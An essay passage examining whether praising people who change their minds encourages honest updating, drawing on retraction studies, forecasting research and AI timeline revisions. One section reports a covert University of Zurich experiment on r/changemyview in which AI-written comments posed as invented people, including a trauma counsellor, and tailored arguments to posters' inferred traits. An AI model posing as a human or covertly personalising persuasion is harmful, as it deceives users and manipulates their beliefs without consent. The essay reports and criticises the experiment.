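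So talking about justice makes a later reversal more damaging to a politician's reputation. But the comparison was with other politicians who had also switched, so it doesn't show that a politician who has come to think his old position unjust should keep defending it. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies of this kind leave out details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. In one study, Kreps and colleagues did supply such a detail, saying that an event such as spending time with a prisoner on death row had changed the leader's mind. Participants still considered the leader a hypocrite, but they also thought the change more courageous.

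This is close to Harris's case. He made a moral demand of his readers, then gave it up after hearing from people it had hurt, so a reader might reasonably call him both brave and a hypocrite.

Preparing your audience may also help. According to *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, you will seem less hypocritical if your reversal is less of a surprise. A few days before he conceded, Muehlhauser had done this, perhaps unintentionally, by publishing a list of reasons he might be wrong.

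### Retractions

Scientists can also admit an error by asking a journal to retract their paper, which leaves a record that other researchers can follow for years. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied what happened to the authors' 45,039 earlier papers after 667 retractions. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had almost the same number of citations up to the retraction.

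Citations to the authors' earlier work didn't measurably fall when the authors had reported the problem themselves. When they hadn't, citations fell by 4.7 percent in the first two years and by 12.5 percent after five years or more. An author had about 26 earlier papers on average, so even a small loss on each adds up.

This is the best evidence that admitting error helps a reputation, because it comes from real careers. But people who fabricate data rarely report themselves, so self-reported retractions are probably more likely than others to involve innocent mistakes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this. Other scientists may have forgiven these authors mainly because their errors were honest, rather than because they confessed. To find out, you would have to compare honest errors that authors reported with honest errors that somebody else exposed.

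Reporting your own error doesn't protect the retracted paper's citations, either. Five years later, self-reported papers had lost 86 percent of their yearly citations, slightly more than the 82 percent lost by the others. A scientist whose finding has only failed to replicate can mostly avoid this loss by keeping quiet. According to *Self-correction in science*, retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any.

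We also learn little from citation counts about the people who give up. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) followed 14,579 researchers who had papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who eventually stopped publishing, about 46 percent did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many young researchers leave science anyway, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the researchers who had retractions with similar scientists who had none, and found that those with retractions left earlier.

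Authors were much more likely to leave science if they had published their first paper no more than three years before the retraction. They were also much more likely to leave if their papers involved misconduct or plagiarism rather than a mistake. Those who stayed kept and gained more collaborators than their matched counterparts, but the collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive.

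Publicity seems to make a retraction more damaging to a scientist's career. About three quarters of the retracted papers attracted no online attention in the months around the retraction. Among the rest, the more attention a retraction received, the more often its authors left science compared with their matches. Some of this is surely because scandals attract attention, but the pattern should still worry anyone who wants admissions of error to be as public as possible.

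The penalty for misconduct is less certain than these figures suggest. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, a 2025 study, found no statistically significant fall in citations to scholars accused of scientific misconduct, either for their retracted papers or for their other work. The estimates were negative, though, so the study may have missed a real loss.

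### Whether respect leads to more admissions

Even if observers respect people who admit they were wrong, praising them won't necessarily lead others to admit their own errors. Those others may already know that they would gain respect and hold back for some other reason.

John and colleagues found signs that people already know a concession can impress observers. They asked 198 people to imagine changing their minds, or refusing to, after reading evidence against an answer they had given. The participants correctly predicted that changing their minds would make them look more intelligent and less confident.

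The last experiment in the paper comes closest to testing whether the promise of respect changes what people do. In it, 816 people considered why an indigenous community in Chile kept refusing a power company's offers for its land. They had to say whether money mattered more or less to the community than preserving its culture, and then they read an interview that contradicted their answer. Before deciding whether to change their answer, they learned that other participants would rate them. Half would earn a bonus of two cents for each point out of ten they received for good judgement, and half would earn the same for confidence. If people do what their audience rewards, those paid for good judgement should have backed down more often, but there was no difference between the groups.

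This is discouraging for Galef, but the reward was tiny. Judging by the predictions in the previous experiment, a participant could expect backing down to raise his score for good judgement by about one point, worth two cents. People may value the respect of those they admire much more than that.

John and colleagues think embarrassment keeps people from backing down. When only one person would see the decision, 56.3 percent backed down, compared with 50.6 percent when twenty people would see it. If they are right, public praise has a drawback, because it needs an audience and the audience makes people reluctant to concede. But the evidence is weak. With about 400 people in each group, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. The paper reports a significant effect, but its coefficients imply that privacy made a difference in only one of the two payment groups.

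Scientists also seem to admire self-correction more than they practise it. Elassad describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to declare publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own findings. It attracted a lot of attention but only 13 submissions. When its founders surveyed 316 researchers, about 12 percent (roughly 38 people) said they had lost confidence in an article because of a mistake for which they took responsibility. Some researchers had probably never heard of the project, but its founders think submissions were low partly because public self-correction is "desirable in the abstract but difficult in practice."

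None of these studies tests Galef's remedy directly. A researcher would have to praise admissions of error in some randomly chosen groups but not others, then count how many real mistakes people admitted afterwards. LessWrong could run a similar test by offering its "Scout Mindset" reaction in only half of its discussions.

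## How rewarding changed minds can mislead

Suppose LessWrong ran that trial and found that praise makes people admit error more often. The extra admissions would be worth having only if those people had really changed their minds, and for good reasons, and the people praising them often can't tell whether either is true.

### Changes that nobody believes

Forecasting tournaments penalize people for pretending to change their minds. Many of them use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If you believe that an event is 70 percent likely and say so, you can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you say 50 percent instead, you will score 0.25 whatever happens. Pretending makes your expected score 0.04 worse, so you benefit from it only if the reward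 for changing your mind is worth more to you than that difference.

The expected penalty is always the square of the gap between what you believe and what you announce, so small pretences are barely penalized. Announcing 65 percent when you believe 70 adds an expected penalty of only 0.0025. A community that praises every small update will therefore get false ones, and in ordinary conversation nobody scores forecasts, so there is no such penalty at all. People can also lie about where they started. Someone who has always been at 50 percent can say he used to be at 90, and nobody can check if he never published the old forecast.

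Other people can praise someone for a change of mind that never happened, because they see only the announcement. It is harder to take private pride in one, since a man whose estimate is secretly still 70 percent knows that he hasn't conceded anything.

*Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) summarises a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers want the market to think they have good information. A new manager has no past decisions to protect, and departing boldly from what everybody expected suggests that she knows something, so she exaggerates. Later in her career, a change suggests that she was wrong before, so she changes too little. If rationalists behave like these managers, newcomers will make the showiest updates and the best-known members will resist updating.

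In Li's own model, changing one's mind can be a sign of ability. A consultant gives a client an early report and a final one on whether a project is good, and the truth comes out afterwards. Able consultants have better first impressions, so a change looks suspicious, and a mediocre consultant may repeat his first report even when new information contradicts it. Suppose an able consultant's first impression is right 70 percent of the time and his second 90 percent, while a mediocre consultant's are right 50 and 60 percent of the time. When the two impressions conflict, the first is right 21 percent of the time for the able consultant and 40 percent for the mediocre one. Repeating the first report is therefore a much better gamble for the mediocre consultant, who looks as though he knew all along if that report proves right.

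A consultant who changes his report may well be the able one. This is true only if able consultants improve faster than mediocre ones as information comes in, and clients pay far more for the very best advice. If clients care less about accuracy, consistency looks better. If mediocre consultants improve faster, both able and mediocre consultants stick to their first report, which makes the final report worthless.

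Li's model does not include praise for changing one's mind. A little praise might help, because it would compensate the mediocre consultant for giving up his gamble. Too much would tempt consultants to report a change even when their two impressions agreed. Instead of offering praise, the client could ask for a single report at the end. The consultant would then have no earlier report to defend, but the client would lose whatever value the first impression had.

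### Moving too much

People who change their minds sincerely can also do it too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to detect this without knowing what evidence a person saw. If a person gives a claim probability p, her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero once she is certain. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational believer, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

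A rational person can't predict the direction of her next revision, so her next probability, q, is on average equal to her current one, p. The expected value of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q², minus p². The expected fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q) is the same amount.

Someone who starts at 50 percent and goes to 80, 30, 80 and 30 has a total movement of 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.84. A rational person who starts at 50 percent averages 0.25 by the time the question is settled. The first person has already moved more than three times as much and is hardly more certain than when she began.

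One such path doesn't prove that she is irrational, since the news sometimes swings back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement on a single path from 50 percent would have to exceed 2.07 before you could reject rationality with 95 percent confidence, though in their simulations the actual threshold was about 1.31. But if her paths average 0.84 over many questions, she is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Stubbornness is harder to detect, because too little movement on a single path can never prove that a person is irrational.

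They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' predictions moved 20 percent too much, and those who made large changes on one question tended to make them on others. Rewarding people like these for changing their minds could lead them to overadjust even more.

Galef could reply that the best forecasters change their minds often. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They made about two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and moved 11 points. The least accurate group made large, infrequent revisions, which are also the kind most likely to impress an audience.

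Forecasters who moved in small steps did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their success doesn't show that people should make smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 20 to 30 percent larger, accuracy improved very slightly. This is compatible with the finding that forecasts move too much, since someone who goes from 50 percent to 80 and back ends in the same place however large the swing. Frequent updating, by contrast, was the best predictor of how good someone's last forecast was, though it didn't predict how good their first was.

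In *Reflections on The Scout Mindset*, Brobin (2026) writes that Galef's book brought him closer to the truth overall, but he also describes changing his mind too much at once. After reading a book arguing that people have a profound obligation to protect humanity's long-term future, he adopted it as more or less his whole worldview "because of the scout mindset". He now calls this a major mistake, because he had heard only one side. He also noticed that other people reject his stranger ideas without offering a counterargument, as though they had an immune system for them. This can be sensible in someone who knows that a clever writer could persuade him of almost anything, even though it looks like soldier mindset.

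### Converts and defectors

If Kling is right that groups gain by rewarding loyalty, they will be tempted to praise people who change their minds in the group's favour and punish those who go the other way. He suspects that soldier mindset is so hard to give up because what helps the individual conflicts with what helps the group.

Selective praise also misleads onlookers. Suppose two camps, each of 100 people, disagree about a question on which the evidence is evenly balanced, and every year ten people in each camp honestly switch sides. One camp celebrates its converts and shuns its defectors, so all ten converts announce their change of mind but only two defectors do. An onlooker who sees ten people publicly admit error in one direction and two in the other reasonably concludes that the evidence favours the camp that celebrates its converts.

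There is little evidence that people judge a change of mind by whether it favours their own side. Kreps and colleagues found that people were slightly more lenient towards politicians who had moved to their side, but the participants were strangers judging a fictional politician, and a community has much more at stake when one of its own members leaves.

Galef's examples don't show whether her readers admire people for admitting they were wrong or only for coming to agree with them. Most of her readers probably agree that Joshua Harris was right to retract his book against dating, and nobody now doubts that the Golgi apparatus exists. A better test, for Galef as well as her readers, would be whether they can admire someone who considered the evidence carefully and moved from a view they share to one they reject.

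A group can reduce the problem by having no position of its own to defend. On r/changemyview, every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the poster's opinion, whatever that opinion is, so the forum rewards people for changing their minds in any direction. But this leaves its users open to persuasion by anyone who is good at arguing.

### AI comments on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum to see how often they would win deltas. Their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three ways of generating the comments. In the first, language models were given only the post. In the second, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the poster's history. In the third, the researchers used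 a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and a model chose which one to publish.

The personalised comments won deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and those from the specially trained model 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human commenters. The personalised version did better than about 99 percent of individual users. The researchers had answered 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they were later deleted, so these rates cover only 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 percent, which is much less impressive but still well above the human rate.

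Many of the comments relied on invented identities and experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed an identity and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. A user who changed her mind because of what an account posing as a trauma counsellor told her may have reasoned well from what she thought was evidence.

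The users hadn't agreed to the experiment, and the forum bans AI-written comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued the subject was important enough to justify it, and said they had checked every comment for harm. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

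The experiment may also have damaged the custom of awarding deltas, which it exploited. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A user who suspects that a commenter is a bot has good reason to withhold a delta, and a human mistaken for a bot then misses out on a delta for a sound argument.

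AI systems probably don't need false life stories to win arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with participants who had consented but weren't told whether their partner was human. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with only labelling it as AI. The label alone didn't make people more alert to persuasion. But someone running a secret campaign won't disclose it, so a forum that rewards concessions also has to consider who is persuading people to make them.

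### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project forecasts the development of AI and publishes its changes of mind in detail. In April 2025, its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Alexander is the blogger who reviewed Galef's book. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median dates were somewhat later.

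Later in 2025, the dates moved back. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported a revised date of about 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which exaggerated the change. It admitted it hadn't published the comparable figures very prominently.

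The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update made the dates only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

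Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. If METR's estimate is right, a big change was appropriate. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would justify a much smaller change.

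The belief-movement test can't show whether the dates swung too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that no such limit applies to an expected value, such as a date, unless you also know how uncertain the forecaster was. An honest forecaster's date can slip a little later each month that nothing dramatic happens, then jump earlier when something does. To apply the test, you need the probability of a fixed event. For example, if Kokotajlo's probability of such AI arriving before 2029 had gone from 50 to 80 percent, the movement would be only 0.09.

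Wiblin (2026) asked whether evidence or just mood had driven the wider swings in AI forecasts during 2025. The published reasons make mood a less likely explanation for this group's changes. Those changes also haven't all suited its position. Its November dates support its call for a pause in frontier AI development, but in 2025 it published later dates that weakened the case for urgency.

Readers seem to have preferred the dramatic change. The November post has 209 likes on Substack, while the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, has 118. In the August post, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that little had changed and that they were somewhat more confident. The November news was far more important, which surely explains much of the gap. Still, the August post improved the group's methods, and a community that wants good forecasts should value that as much as a new date.

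### Praising the reason and the record

A group can avoid much of this trouble by praising people for the reasons they give and their record of being right. Other people can check a stated reason. For example, anyone who thinks METR's estimate is too high knows which part of the November forecast to distrust. The group can also praise someone who studies the same evidence and explains why it didn't change her mind. She may be right, and she has no motive to fake a change if she can earn praise without one.

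But good reasons are easy to invent, especially for a language model, so the track record matters too. It should be scored on more than calibration, which means that events you call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, show that a forecaster can always make his calibration error as small as he likes, and recommend the Brier score because it also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones.

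A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, which had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress as badly as the general public did. The AI Futures Project has graded itself on the subject it forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on their numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

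Records take years to build, so an early sign of skill would be useful. Atanasov and colleagues suggest frequent small updates, which worked as a sign in a tournament that didn't reward updating. Once people earn praise for small updates, they can fake them at a penalty of 0.0025 each. It is more useful for a newcomer to write down a probability and her reasons for it before hearing the other side. If she later says that an argument moved her from 90 percent to 50, everyone can see that she started at 90.
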